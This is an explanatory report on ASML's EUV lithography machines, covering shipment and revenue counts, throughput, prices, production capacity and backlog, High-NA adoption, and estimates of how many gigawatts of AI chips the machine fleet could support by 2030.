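# ASML EUV lithography machines: shipments, production capacity and the supply of AI chips

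## How many EUV machines has ASML shipped, how fast are they and what do they cost?

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on computer chips using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV machines. Chipmakers use them for the most intricate layers of AI processors and, increasingly, of the memory chips that sit beside those processors. Forecasting the supply of AI computing therefore requires a count of ASML's machines, but published counts often disagree.

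Factories make many chips together on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes how a factory builds up the wafer in layers. For each layer, the factory deposits a film of material on the wafer and coats it with a light-sensitive photoresist. A lithography machine projects a pattern from a mask onto the resist. The factory then develops the resist, etches away the excess material and strips off the remaining resist. It repeats these steps for every layer, so a wafer can take up to six months to finish.

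The machine prints one small area of the wafer at a time, moving the wafer slightly between prints. One full run over the wafer is called a pass. A simple layer needs one pass. If the pattern is too fine to print at once, the factory splits it over two or more masks and makes a pass for each, which engineers call multiple patterning. A leading-edge wafer needs many EUV passes.

How fine a machine can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

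smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ stands for everything else about the process. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older method, uses longer wavelengths. The most advanced DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. Wavelength divided by NA is 143 nanometres for these machines, 41 for ASML's standard EUV machines (the NXE series, or "low-NA", with an NA of 0.33) and 25 for the newer EXE series ("High-NA", with an NA of 0.55). At equal k₁, low-NA EUV therefore prints about 3.5 times finer than the best DUV, and High-NA about 1.7 times finer again. DUV machines still print the majority of layers, because most layers do not need finer resolution.

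### Machines per year

| Year | EUV machines | Of which High-NA | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2 | – | shipped |
| 2016 | 5 | – | shipped |
| 2017 | 10 | – | shipped |
| 2018 | 18 | – | shipped |
| 2019 | 26 | – | shipped |
| 2020 | 31 | – | counted as revenue |
| 2021 | 42 | – | counted as revenue |
| 2022 | 40 | – | counted as revenue |
| 2023 | 53 | – | counted as revenue |
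| 2024 | 44 | 2 | counted as revenue |
| 2025 | 48 | 4 | counted as revenue |
| 2026 | about 65 | not included | ASML's low-NA capacity for the year |

The first four rows come from WikiChip, a reference site on chip technology, and leave out the few development machines that ASML delivered before 2015. For 2019, WikiChip lists only 17 machines, all of them NXE:3400Bs. The total of 26 comes from AnandTech's *ASML Ramps Up EUV Scanners Production*, and the other nine were presumably the newer NXE:3400C. AnandTech's table also includes forecasts of 35 machines for 2020 and 45 to 50 for 2021, both of which proved too high. The rows for 2020 to 2023 use the commonly cited counts from ASML's yearly results, and those for the last two full years come from the annual report.

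The rows from 2017 to 2021 appear consistent with an outside count from the trade site SemiWiki, which reported that ASML had shipped 136 EUV machines by the end of March 2022. Those rows add up to 127, which leaves a plausible nine for the first quarter of 2022. This also suggests that SemiWiki's count starts with the NXE:3400B of 2017, the first model meant for high-volume manufacturing, and omits the seven older machines.

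The 65 machines expected for 2026 would exceed the 40 to 55 a year that had been usual since 2021. ASML (2026) gave the figure in July as its low-NA capacity for the year, and it is 48 percent higher than the 44 low-NA machines of 2025. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML expects its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand.

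### Why the counts disagree

ASML recognized revenue from 48 EUV machines in 2025 (44 low-NA and four High-NA), up from 44 in 2024 (42 low-NA and two High-NA). Some sources give 44 for 2025 because they count only low-NA machines. Comparing that figure with the 2024 total, which includes High-NA, wrongly suggests that there was no growth.

The other difficulty is that the number of machines ASML ships in a period can differ from the number on which it books revenue. Tom's Hardware writes that ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, but 48 is the number on which it booked revenue. For the last quarter of 2022, ASML reported shipping 18 EUV machines and booking revenue on only 13, according to AllMind's transcript, *ASML Q4 2022 Earnings Call*. A year earlier, the figures were 12 and 11, according to StatementDog's transcript, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2021 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

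The cause was a practice that ASML calls fast shipment. To get machines to customers sooner, ASML skipped some factory testing and did the final tests at the customer's site. It could book the sale only after the customer had formally accepted the machine. Fast shipments moved about €3.1 billion of revenue, from machines of all kinds, from 2022 into 2023. The table's figure of 40 EUV machines for 2022 is therefore lower than the number that left the factory, and some of the 53 for 2023 had shipped the year before. The two ways of counting converge over several years, but for a single year, and especially a single quarter, the revenue count is a poor guide to when capacity arrived.

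High-NA machines show the same lag. Tom's Hardware appears to count ten delivered by early 2026: one at Intel, one at the memory maker SK hynix and eight with other customers. ASML had booked revenue on six by the end of 2025.

### The installed base

The table totals 312 machines from 2017 to 2025, six of them High-NA. This is an upper limit on the installed base (all the machines customers have), excluding the seven from 2015 and 2016 and any shipped but not yet counted as revenue. None of the machines is in China, where export controls bar their sale.

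Outside estimates from early 2026 were somewhat lower, at 250 to 300. The difference is easy to explain if some machines are no longer in production use. ASML says that about 95 percent of all the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, which would mean 296 of the 312 EUV machines. That estimate is crude, because the 95 percent figure includes DUV machines that are decades old. Excluding the 28 machines from 2017 and 2018, which are the slowest production models and some of which may now do only development work, leaves 284. About 300 is a reasonable round number for the end of 2025. If ASML delivers the roughly 65 low-NA machines it plans, the total will be about 365 a year later, plus any High-NA machines it adds.

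A bare total treats a machine of 2018 and a machine of 2025 as equals, though, and they are far from equal.

### Speed

ASML rates each model's throughput in wafers per hour, counting each pass of a wafer through the machine as one wafer. The figure means little unless the dose is also given, because a higher dose takes longer to deliver. The dose is the light energy that the machine puts on each square centimetre of resist.

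| Machine | Rated wafers per hour | Dose (mJ/cm²) | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 125, later 155 | 20 | – |
| NXE:3400C | 170 | 20 | – |
| NXE:3400C | 135 | 30 | – |
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 30 | about 93% |
| NXE:3800E | 195 at launch, then 220 | 30 | – |
| EXE:5000 (High-NA) | about 110 | not stated | – |
| EXE:5200B (High-NA) | 175 | not stated | – |

The two entries for the NXE:3400C show why the dose matters. At an equal dose of 30 millijoules, its successor, the NXE:3600D, was 18 or 19 percent faster, in line with the 15 to 20 percent in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, although its headline figure is lower, at 160 wafers an hour against 170. The NXE:3400B's dose is inferred to be 20 millijoules, because ASML describes the increase from its 125 wafers an hour to the NXE:3400C's 170 as a 35 percent gain, and the 170 figure is for 20 millijoules.

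Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond* gives the NXE:3800E's throughput as 195 wafers an hour at delivery and 220 after an upgrade. ASML's annual report gives 220 in its product pages and 230 in an interview with the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet. The 230 figure looks like the most recent, though the interview doesn't include the dose. ASML also names a successor, the NXE:3800F, among its development projects for 2025, but gives no throughput for it.

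The annual report gives a speed of 175 wafers an hour for the High-NA EXE:5200B, 60 percent more than the EXE:5000, which implies about 110 for the older model. These figures are given without an exposure dose, so they aren't directly comparable with the 220 wafers an hour above.

There is less data on availability, the share of time a machine is ready to work. SemiWiki reported in 2022 that availability was a little below 90 percent for EUV machines overall, about 93 percent for the new NXE:3600D and about 95 percent for DUV machines. Even an available machine does not run at its rated speed all day. ASML demonstrated just over 2,000 wafers a day with the NXE:3400C under memory-factory conditions, about half of what the machine would process in 24 hours at its rated 170 wafers an hour.

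### What a stronger light source does

ASML's two ratings for the NXE:3400C let us estimate how much of the time per wafer depends on the exposure dose. At 20 millijoules a wafer takes 21.2 seconds (3,600 divided by 170), and at 30 it takes 26.7. The extra 10 millijoules therefore add 5.5 seconds, so the full 30 account for about 16.5. The remaining 10 seconds or so must be spent on steps that don't depend on brightness, such as loading the wafer, aligning it and moving it from one exposure to the next.

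ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* attributes the machine's higher speed to a stronger light source and a new lower module, which has a new wafer handler and faster stages (the tables that carry the wafer). Paul van Gerven writes in the trade magazine Bits&Chips that the stages came from the High-NA programme. High-NA optics reduce throughput, so ASML built much more powerful stages to compensate, then used them in the low-NA machine too.

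The source makes EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of tin. Each droplet turns into a plasma that emits the light, and a curved mirror called the collector gathers it and sends it towards the wafer. Klaus Hummler, an engineer on ASML's sources, attributes the current generation's higher power to a better droplet generator, a stronger carbon dioxide laser, an improved collector and finer control of the plasma.

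ASML has since shown a 1,000-watt source in a pre-series machine, up from 600 watts. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, the technology should be ready for mass production by 2030 and allow 330 wafers an hour, 50 percent more than the NXE:3800E. The more powerful source may not be enough to reach that speed by itself. Raising the power from 600 to 1,000 watts cuts exposure time by 40 percent, while the total time per wafer would have to fall from 16.4 seconds on an NXE:3800E running at 220 wafers an hour to 10.9 seconds. For shorter exposure to save all 5.5 seconds, exposure would have to take up about 83 percent of the present cycle. On the NXE:3400C at the same dose, it took up about 62 percent. The share on the NXE:3800E may well be different, but ASML will probably have to speed up the mechanics again too.

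### Upgrades to machines already installed

ASML can also bring much of this progress to machines it has already sold. According to WikiChip, the NXE:3400B came with a 200-watt source that ASML could later raise to 250 watts. In 2025 ASML upgraded NXE:3800E machines in customers' factories to the full 220 wafers an hour, a gain of 13 percent for a machine that started at 195. A hundred such upgrades, which the shipment table doesn't count, would add as much rated throughput as about 11 new machines.

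The number of machines ASML has upgraded is not public, but its sales figures give an idea of the scale. ASML reports upgrades and maintenance, for both DUV and EUV machines, together as installed-base sales. These rose from €6.5 billion in 2024 to €8.2 billion in 2025, which ASML attributes to upgrades of NXE machines, a larger installed base and heavier use of the machines by some customers. Installed-base sales were €5.25 billion in the first half of 2026. They were another €3.29 billion in the third quarter, with strong demand for productivity upgrades, according to *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界. That brings the total for the first three quarters to €8.54 billion, more than in all of 2025.

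So shipment counts understate the growth in EUV capacity, by an amount that outsiders can only guess at.

### Prices

ASML does not publish a price list. The usual substitute is to divide its EUV revenue by the number of machines behind it:

| Period | EUV revenue | Machines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €2.8 billion | 26 | €108 million |
| Q4 2021 | €1.6 billion | 11 | €145 million |
| Q4 2022 | €2.3 billion | 13 | €177 million |
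| 2024 | €8.3 billion | 44 | €188 million |
| 2025 | €11.6 billion | 48 | €242 million |

The 2019 revenue is from the results interview in Alpha Spread's *ASML Holding NV*, and the 2025 revenue is from Tom's Hardware. The 2024 figure is ASML's system sales of €21.8 billion multiplied by the 38 percent EUV share that Tom's Hardware reports.

The €242 million for 2025 is an average across two products with different prices. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts a High-NA machine at around €350 million and an ordinary one at €170 million to €200 million. The High-NA price is consistent with ASML's accounts, where the company attributes €0.7 billion of its 2025 sales growth to the High-NA EXE series. Sales of that series rose from two machines to four, which works out to €350 million for each additional machine. At the exchange rate of the time, that is a little over $400 million, the price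 most often quoted in dollars.

Subtracting four machines at €350 million each from the total leaves €10.2 billion for 44 low-NA machines, or €232 million each, well above heise's range. The same calculation for 2024 gives about €180 million, well within the range, so the range probably reflects the older mix of models. The average rose almost 30 percent in one year mostly because customers switched from the NXE:3600D to the NXE:3800E.

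The average also understates what some customers have paid in total for their machine, because ASML counts part of the revenue as installed-base sales. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, wrote that the NXE:3800E upgrades had shifted "a substantial portion of EUV system revenue" into that category.

The outlook for 2026 suggests that the jump will not be repeated. ASML expects EUV revenue to grow by more than 45 percent, and the number of low-NA machines should grow at about the same rate.

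The price of ASML's EUV machines appears to have risen faster than their throughput. AnandTech reported that the NXE:3400C would cost about 30 percent more than the NXE:3400B. If the 26 machines of 2019 were 17 NXE:3400Bs and nine NXE:3400Cs, that year's average price implies roughly €98 million for the NXE:3400B and €127 million for the NXE:3400C. From the NXE:3400C to the NXE:3800E, the price rose by about 83 percent, to €232 million, while throughput at 30 millijoules rose by 63 percent, from 135 to 220 wafers an hour. The price per wafer of hourly throughput therefore rose from about €0.94 million to €1.05 million. It was €1.11 million in the last quarter of 2022, if most of that quarter's machines were the NXE:3600D.

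These figures are rough. They rely on an assumed mix and ignore inflation, better availability and finer printing. By these estimates, the cost per unit of low-NA speed has barely changed since 2019, because ASML's price per machine has risen about as fast as machine speed. A customer who spends twice as much gets roughly twice the rated throughput, with fewer machines and less factory space than older models would need.

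A High-NA machine costs €350 million and processes 175 wafers an hour. That is €2 million for each wafer per hour of capacity, nearly double the figure for low-NA machines. The purchase makes sense where one High-NA pass replaces two or three low-NA passes on the same layer, which is what ASML designed the machine to do. In July, ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) that Intel was the first to use it this way in a high-volume logic product, for certain layers of a laptop processor.

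## How many machines can ASML build, and what limits it?

ASML expects to ship about 65 low-NA machines in 2026, more than in any earlier year but well below the capacity it was planning in 2022. Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand* reports that ASML then aimed to be able to build 90 EUV and 600 DUV machines a year by 2025–2026, and 20 High-NA machines a year by 2027–2028.

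| Date of plan | What ASML planned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025–2026 | 48 in 2025, about 65 low-NA expected in 2026 |
| 2022 | Capacity for 20 High-NA machines a year by 2027–2028 | About 13 in total running or on their way by September 2026 |
| April 2026 | 60 low-NA machines in 2026, capacity for 80 in 2027 | ASML raised both figures in July |
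| July 2026 | About 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and possibly 110 in 2028 | In October ASML said this would not meet demand |

The April figures are from a Reuters story that Nenni reposted in *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI chip demand boosts new orders* (2026). MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* gives both as minimums. In July ASML announced a 30 percent increase for 2027 and said it was investigating another 30 percent for 2028. The round numbers 85 and 110 are from the investor call, in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

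In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in an interview published as *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that even two increases of 30 percent would not meet customers' demand. ASML is looking for more capacity "especially in 2028 and beyond", so output in 2027 will probably stay close to 85 machines.

### Why ASML missed the 2022 target

The main limit in 2025 was probably a lack of orders. ASML sold 48 EUV machines that year, 53 percent of the capacity it had planned. ASML's *Financial performance* reports sales of 279 DUV machines, which is less than half of the planned 600. DUV is a much older product, and a shortage of EUV mirrors or light sources can't explain its shortfall. ASML's explanation is that demand for mainstream chips outside China was weak, and that early in the year only a few of its customers were benefiting from AI.

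ASML's forecasts from the time fit this account. In October 2025, ASML (2025) said only that it did not expect 2026 sales to fall below 2025 sales. A company with more EUV orders than it could fill would be unlikely to give such a cautious forecast. ASML still met the goal it set in 2022 of €30 billion to €40 billion in revenue for 2025, with sales of €32.7 billion. Higher prices and more upgrade work helped make up for the shortfall in machines.

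In 2026 supply limited shipments more than demand did. ASML raised its planned output from 60 to 65 machines within three months and still found buyers. If it had really had capacity for 90, it could presumably have raised output further. Most likely, ASML slowed its expansion while orders were weak, then could not catch up when they returned. Something similar happened with immersion DUV machines. Fouquet said that in autumn 2025 ASML had planned to ship considerably fewer of them in 2026, but strong demand brought the plan back up to about 130.

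### The parts of a machine

An EUV machine has four main parts, and ASML can finish only as many machines as it has complete sets.

The light source, which fires a laser at droplets of tin, comes from ASML's site in San Diego. ASML acquired the light-source business by buying the American company Cymer in 2013. The German company Trumpf makes the laser.

The mirrors come from Carl Zeiss SMT, also in Germany. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss has to polish them to within a fraction of a nanometre, because even tiny bumps would scatter the light and blur the pattern.

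The reticle stage, which ASML builds in Wilton, Connecticut, carries the mask (also called a reticle). The wafer stage, built in the Netherlands, carries the wafer. The two stages have to move in step while the machine prints. In a low-NA machine the optics shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size, so the mask has to travel four times as fast as the wafer, and an error of a few nanometres can ruin the chip.

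ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and roughly 80 percent of the materials in its products come from outside the company, according to its annual report. Many of these suppliers have suppliers of their own, with specialized equipment and staff. A new polishing machine at Zeiss, for instance, adds no capacity until Zeiss has installed it and trained people to use it.

Zeiss is the clearest case of ASML's dependence on one company, because ASML can't buy EUV mirrors from anyone else. ASML had €1.9 billion in outstanding loans to Zeiss at the end of 2025, up from €1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a longform.social analysis of ASML's annual report. The loans pay for Zeiss's investment in its own factories. The same analysis concludes that Zeiss's capacity will determine ASML's for the foreseeable future. That may be too strong, since any of the other parts could run short first.

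ASML expects to build almost none of the older NXE:3600D after 2026, for example, even though customers are still expanding production of the 3-nanometre chips they make with it. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, explained in July that the model needs its own type of Zeiss optics and that the supply was running out.

Assembly adds further delay. ASML builds and tests each machine in Veldhoven, takes it apart for transport, then reassembles it and tests it further in the customer's factory, so the company needs skilled teams in both places. ASML is also investing in homes around Veldhoven because its growth has strained the local housing market.

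### More machines from the same buildings

ASML is raising output mainly by building each machine faster. Dassen told reporters that a few quarters earlier, each machine took about 22 weeks from the start of cleanroom production to shipping. ASML is now trying to cut that to 15 or 16 weeks, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster as AI demand outstrips*. Some of the time saved comes from shorter tests, which Dassen said ASML could introduce without lowering quality. ASML is also converting research cleanroom space to production.

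The number of machines under construction at any time is the yearly output multiplied by the build time in years. By this rough calculation, ASML would have had about 20 in progress at once when it built 48 a year and each took 22 weeks. With room for the same 20 and a build time of 15.5 weeks, it could finish about 68 a year, close to the plan for 2026. Reaching 110 a year would require room for about 33, even at 15.5 weeks each.

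Fouquet says ASML can find that space in its existing cleanrooms, possibly because of the 2022 plan. Building 90 machines a year at 22 weeks each would have required about 38 places. If ASML put up the buildings for that plan, it already has enough room to build 110 a year, and parts and people are the tighter limits. Dassen has said ASML is working closely with Zeiss to increase output.

Xinhua reports that ASML began work on a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026. The campus is for the longer term, and the plans for 85 and 110 machines do not depend on it.

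The machines shipped in 2027 will also be faster on average. Dassen estimated that 30 percent more machines in 2027 would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than the machines shipped in 2026, because ASML will no longer ship the slower NXE:3600D. If nearly all the 2027 machines run at 230 wafers an hour, this implies that the NXE:3600D makes up around a third of 2026 shipments. The first NXE:3800F machines, rated at 260 wafers an hour, will arrive in small numbers in 2027.

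### Bookings and backlog

Investors long judged demand for ASML's machines by its bookings, the value of the orders it accepts in a quarter. Bookings add to the backlog, the value of accepted orders that ASML has not yet delivered and counted as sales. A machine usually appears in sales roughly six to 18 months after it is ordered, according to Toby Sterling of Reuters.

| Quarter | Bookings | Of which EUV |
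|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | €2.6 billion | – |
| Q4 2024 | €7.1 billion | – |
| Q3 2025 | €5.4 billion | €3.6 billion |
| Q4 2025 | €13.2 billion | €7.4 billion |

One quarter's bookings have been a poor guide to the following year. Bookings of €2.6 billion in late 2024 looked like the start of a slump, but ASML's sales rose 15.6 percent in 2025. Van Gerven (2025) recalls in *ASML cautions against euphoria after solid quarter* that a jump in bookings at the end of 2023 raised expectations for 2024. However, the number of EUV machines that ASML counted as revenue fell from 53 in 2023 to 44 in 2024.

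The increase in late 2025 was more informative. ASML (2026) reported fourth-quarter bookings of €13.2 billion. That was nearly double the analysts' average estimate of €6.85 billion, according to Bloomberg's *ASML Investors Press Executives on Outlook Despite Bookings Beat* (2026). Analysts still doubted that ASML could expand fast enough to reach the top of its 2026 sales forecast, €39 billion. ASML now expects €44 billion to €45 billion.

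The backlog is steadier, because it adds up several quarters of orders. It stood at €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, of which the newsletter chippub attributes €25.5 billion to EUV. That was 2.2 times ASML's EUV system sales in 2025. ASML therefore had enough EUV orders for much higher sales in 2026, but it was unclear how quickly it could build the machines. Growth of 45 percent would bring EUV sales to about €17 billion in 2026, still well below the backlog at the start of the year. The backlog doesn't show when customers want their machines, so it isn't enough on its own to predict a given year's sales.

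ASML no longer publishes quarterly bookings. It announced the change in January 2025 and last gave the figure in its results for the fourth quarter of that year. According to Reuters' *ASML to stop publishing most-closely watched metric* (2025), the company made the change because it considered bookings too "lumpy" and thought they caused excessive swings in its share price. A large customer can change a quarter's total by ordering a few weeks early or late. ASML still planned to disclose its backlog.

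ASML also argued that its own forecasts were a better guide, because they draw on discussions with chipmakers about their plans. Its forecasts for 2026 have been too low. In January it forecast €34 billion to €39 billion, but its current range starts at €44 billion. Outsiders now have to rely more on these forecasts and have less information to check them against.

### Orders and expressions of interest

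In July ASML had orders for nearly all the low-NA machines it plans to build in 2027 and for a substantial number of those planned for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* notes that customers have begun to make down payments, which makes their orders more expensive to cancel. Fouquet said chipmakers are also more confident in their building plans because they are signing long-term agreements with their own customers.

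But ASML did not have orders for all 110 machines it might build in 2028. Dassen said the company was preparing ahead of orders, based on what customers had told it about their plans. Those plans include Terafab, the chip factory Elon Musk intends to build in Texas, according to Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says*.

By October ASML was taking many orders for 2028. For 2029 and 2030 Fouquet described only "strong interest" in ordering. Interest is weaker evidence of demand than orders, and a shortage may inflate it, because a chipmaker worried about missing out has a reason to ask for a place in the queue before it knows how many machines it will need. In Morningstar's pessimistic scenario, ASML's growth stalls in 2029 and 2030, after the expansion, much as it did in late 2024. ASML and its suppliers would then have spent heavily on capacity they could not fill.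 That risk gives them a reason to expand more slowly than today's demand would justify.

### High-NA

Most of this expansion is in low-NA machines. High-NA has progressed much more slowly. ASML began shipping the first High-NA machine to Intel at the end of 2023, and the two companies finished integrating it in Hillsboro, Oregon, in 2024. The Belgian research institute imec has run a joint High-NA laboratory with ASML in Veldhoven since 2024. SK hynix installed a production model at its factory in Icheon, South Korea, in September 2025.

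TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) reports ten High-NA machines running at four customers in September 2026 and three more in transit or being installed. Two of the customers are Intel and SK hynix, and the other two are most likely Samsung and TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. Dassen gave a lower figure in July, saying shipments were in the "low-single digits", but he was probably talking about a single year.

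These numbers are far below 20 a year. According to a summary of an investor call in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), ASML expects larger shipments only from 2028. Fouquet says the company matches High-NA output to demand, as it does for other machines, so the shortfall seems to come from a lack of orders.

Chipmakers have set different dates for using High-NA in volume production:

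| Company | Planned use in volume production |
|---|---|
| Intel | Some layers of a laptop processor, since 2026 |
| Samsung | Memory (DRAM) by 2028, logic around 2030 |
| SK hynix | Memory (DRAM) in 2028 |
| TSMC | Advanced logic from 2030 |

Intel started a year before ASML had expected anyone to. According to ASML (2026), it has put more than a million wafers through its High-NA machines, including those used for testing and research. The chips made with High-NA have the same yield (the share that work) as those made with low-NA. Intel has approved the relevant layers for both kinds of machine, so it can still make the same product without High-NA. Its experience is good evidence that High-NA machines work in a factory, but much weaker evidence that they are cheaper to use.

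High-NA makes economic sense if one pass costs less than the repeated low-NA passes it replaces. ASML argues that a single pass saves factory space and needs fewer masks and process steps, which lowers the risk of defects and shortens production. Fouquet concedes that the cost advantage will come only when High-NA machines are as mature as low-NA machines are now. He says low-NA EUV went through the same stage in 2018 and 2019, when it was competing with repeated DUV exposures.

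Even at its rated 175 wafers an hour, a High-NA machine costs nearly twice as much per unit of capacity as a low-NA machine. TrendForce reports that the current High-NA model reached only 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests, perhaps because of a different dose or operating mode. At that speed, High-NA capacity costs about 2.5 times as much, so one High-NA pass would have to replace three low-NA passes to pay off on machine cost alone. High-NA compares better when other costs are included, because every extra low-NA pass also needs its own mask, resist and often etching. But low-NA machines keep getting faster, which makes repeated passes cheaper.

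High-NA machines are also harder to use for large chips. With today's six-inch masks, they print only half as much area at a time as low-NA machines, and AI processors are often too big for that area. The chipmaker must then either arrange the design to fit or print it in two halves and join them precisely, which is called stitching.

TSMC has been the most prominent holdout. It called High-NA too expensive, and its engineers believed they could keep improving their chips without $400 million machines (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*). The company changed course in September 2026. ASML (2026) announced that TSMC would use High-NA in production from 2030, at first with existing masks, and that more layers would need it as transistors became more complex.

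The two companies are also leading an effort to introduce 12-inch masks, which would remove the need for stitching. They aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and production-ready machines by 2033. ASML expects the larger masks to raise High-NA productivity by up to 40 percent, according to *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'* (박 and 황, 2026). Mask makers, inspection companies and software firms will have to change their products first.

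## How far does the supply of EUV machines limit AI chip production?

Whether 85 or 110 new machines a year will be enough depends on how many AI chips each machine can make. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated this in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He said that about 3.5 EUV machines can print enough AI chips and memory each year to fill data centres that draw one gigawatt of power. He expects ASML to become the main limit on AI computing in 2028 or 2029.

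### From wafers to gigawatts

Patel's example is Rubin, the Nvidia AI processor due in late 2026. A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes three kinds of wafer:

| Type of wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | – | about 0.1 million |
| Memory (DRAM) | 170,000 | about 5 | about 0.8 million |
| All | 231,000 | – | about 2 million |

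The labels 3 nm and 5 nm are names for generations of chipmaking process, and 3 nm is the newer. Patel gives the wafer counts, the 20 passes and the total of 2 million passes. The split of the remaining 0.9 million passes is inferred. There are too few 5 nm wafers to account for much more than 0.1 million of them, which leaves about five passes for each memory wafer.

Patel assumes that a machine makes 75 passes an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. That comes to about 590,000 passes a year, so 2 million passes take 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

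Patel estimates the number of EUV machines in 2030 by starting with the 250 to 300 already installed and adding 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027, and rising numbers after that, reaching about 100 in 2030. The total is roughly 700 machines, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they make nothing else. Machines that arrive late in 2030 will make few chips that year, so 200 gigawatts is the rate for 2031.

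This is a high ceiling by current standards. Patel estimated that data centres in the United States would add about 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of the 200 gigawatts.

### Is 75 passes an hour realistic?

ASML rates its current low-NA model at 220 or 230 wafers an hour, about three times Patel's figure. Part of the gap comes from the test conditions. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a set of ASML conference slides, specifies a dose of 30 millijoules and a clean collector mirror. In a factory the mirror gets dirty, and difficult layers can need a higher dose.

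A higher dose can slow a machine considerably. The NXE:3600D is rated at 160 wafers an hour at a dose of 30 millijoules. If it spends about 10 seconds per wafer on handling and alignment, as the older NXE:3400C seems to, doubling the dose to 60 millijoules would cut its speed to about 100 wafers an hour. A dose of about 90 millijoules would cut it to 75.

The rest of the gap is lost time. Patel's 90 percent figure allows for maintenance and repairs, but machines also spend time waiting for wafers from other steps, running tests and processing research wafers.

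Patel's figure of 67.5 passes an hour, after the 10 percent of downtime, is over 70 percent higher than the 2022 average implied by ASML's slides. According to the slides, the machines had exposed 59 million wafers by the end of 2021 and 111 million by the end of 2022. These totals must count each pass through a machine separately, because the world makes only a few million leading-edge wafers a year. The fleet grew from 127 to 181 machines during 2022, so each machine averaged about 345,000 passes that year, or 39 an hour around the clock.

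Chen (2023), in *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, used ASML data and found a similar average of 904 wafers a day per machine in late 2022. Chen concluded that the machines either stood idle more than 60 percent of the time or ran far below their rated speed, perhaps because of very high doses. But both averages include shipped machines that were not yet in production. If a machine takes six months to enter production, the 2022 average rises to about 47 passes an hour.

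The busiest machines did much better. Maas and colleagues report that 51 machines each exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022, up from 15 machines in 2021. That is an average of at least 57 wafers an hour over the whole year. One NXE:3600D averaged more than 2,900 wafers a day for a week, about three quarters of its rated speed.

Newer machines are also faster, but Patel left future speed gains out of the estimate for simplicity. Based on a rough count of machine models, the fleet's average rating was about 140 wafers an hour in 2022 and will be about 200 in 2030. If machines in 2030 achieve the same fraction of their rating as in 2022, 700 of them could print chips for about 170 gigawatts a year. If they achieve half their rating, which seems possible when wafers are scarce, they could print chips for about 300 gigawatts a year. So 75 passes an hour is probably too high for the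 machines of early 2026 but reasonable for 2030.

Wafer counts provide a second check. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the world's supply of 3 to 5 nm wafers for chips made in 2025 was 3.2 to 3.5 million. By Patel's figures, one gigawatt requires 61,000 logic wafers, so the entire supply would have been enough for 52 to 57 gigawatts. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the roughly 250 machines that existed at the time should have been enough for about 70 gigawatts. Some of those machines were used for other kinds of chips or for research, so the two results are reasonably close.

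### What moves the ceiling

| Assumption | Gigawatts of AI chips a year |
|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 200 |
| Passes per machine at the 2022 average | 120 |
| Passes per machine 50% higher | 300 |
| 780 machines instead of 700 | 220 |
| Twice as many memory wafers per gigawatt | 140 |
| AI gets 30% of passes | 60 |
| AI gets 30%, and passes per machine are 50% higher | 90 |

Patel's forecast of just over 100 machines a year by 2030 looks low, because ASML may build 110 in 2028. JPMorgan analysts who met Dassen say the company is examining ways to exceed that number, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*. If ASML ships 65 machines in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 a year from 2028, the fleet will reach about 780 by the end of 2030.

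That raises the ceiling by only 11 percent, because so many of the machines that will be running in 2030 are already installed or on order. Thirty extra machines in 2030 would add about 4 percent. Increasing the number of passes each machine makes has a larger effect, which helps explain why chipmakers are buying so many upgrades.

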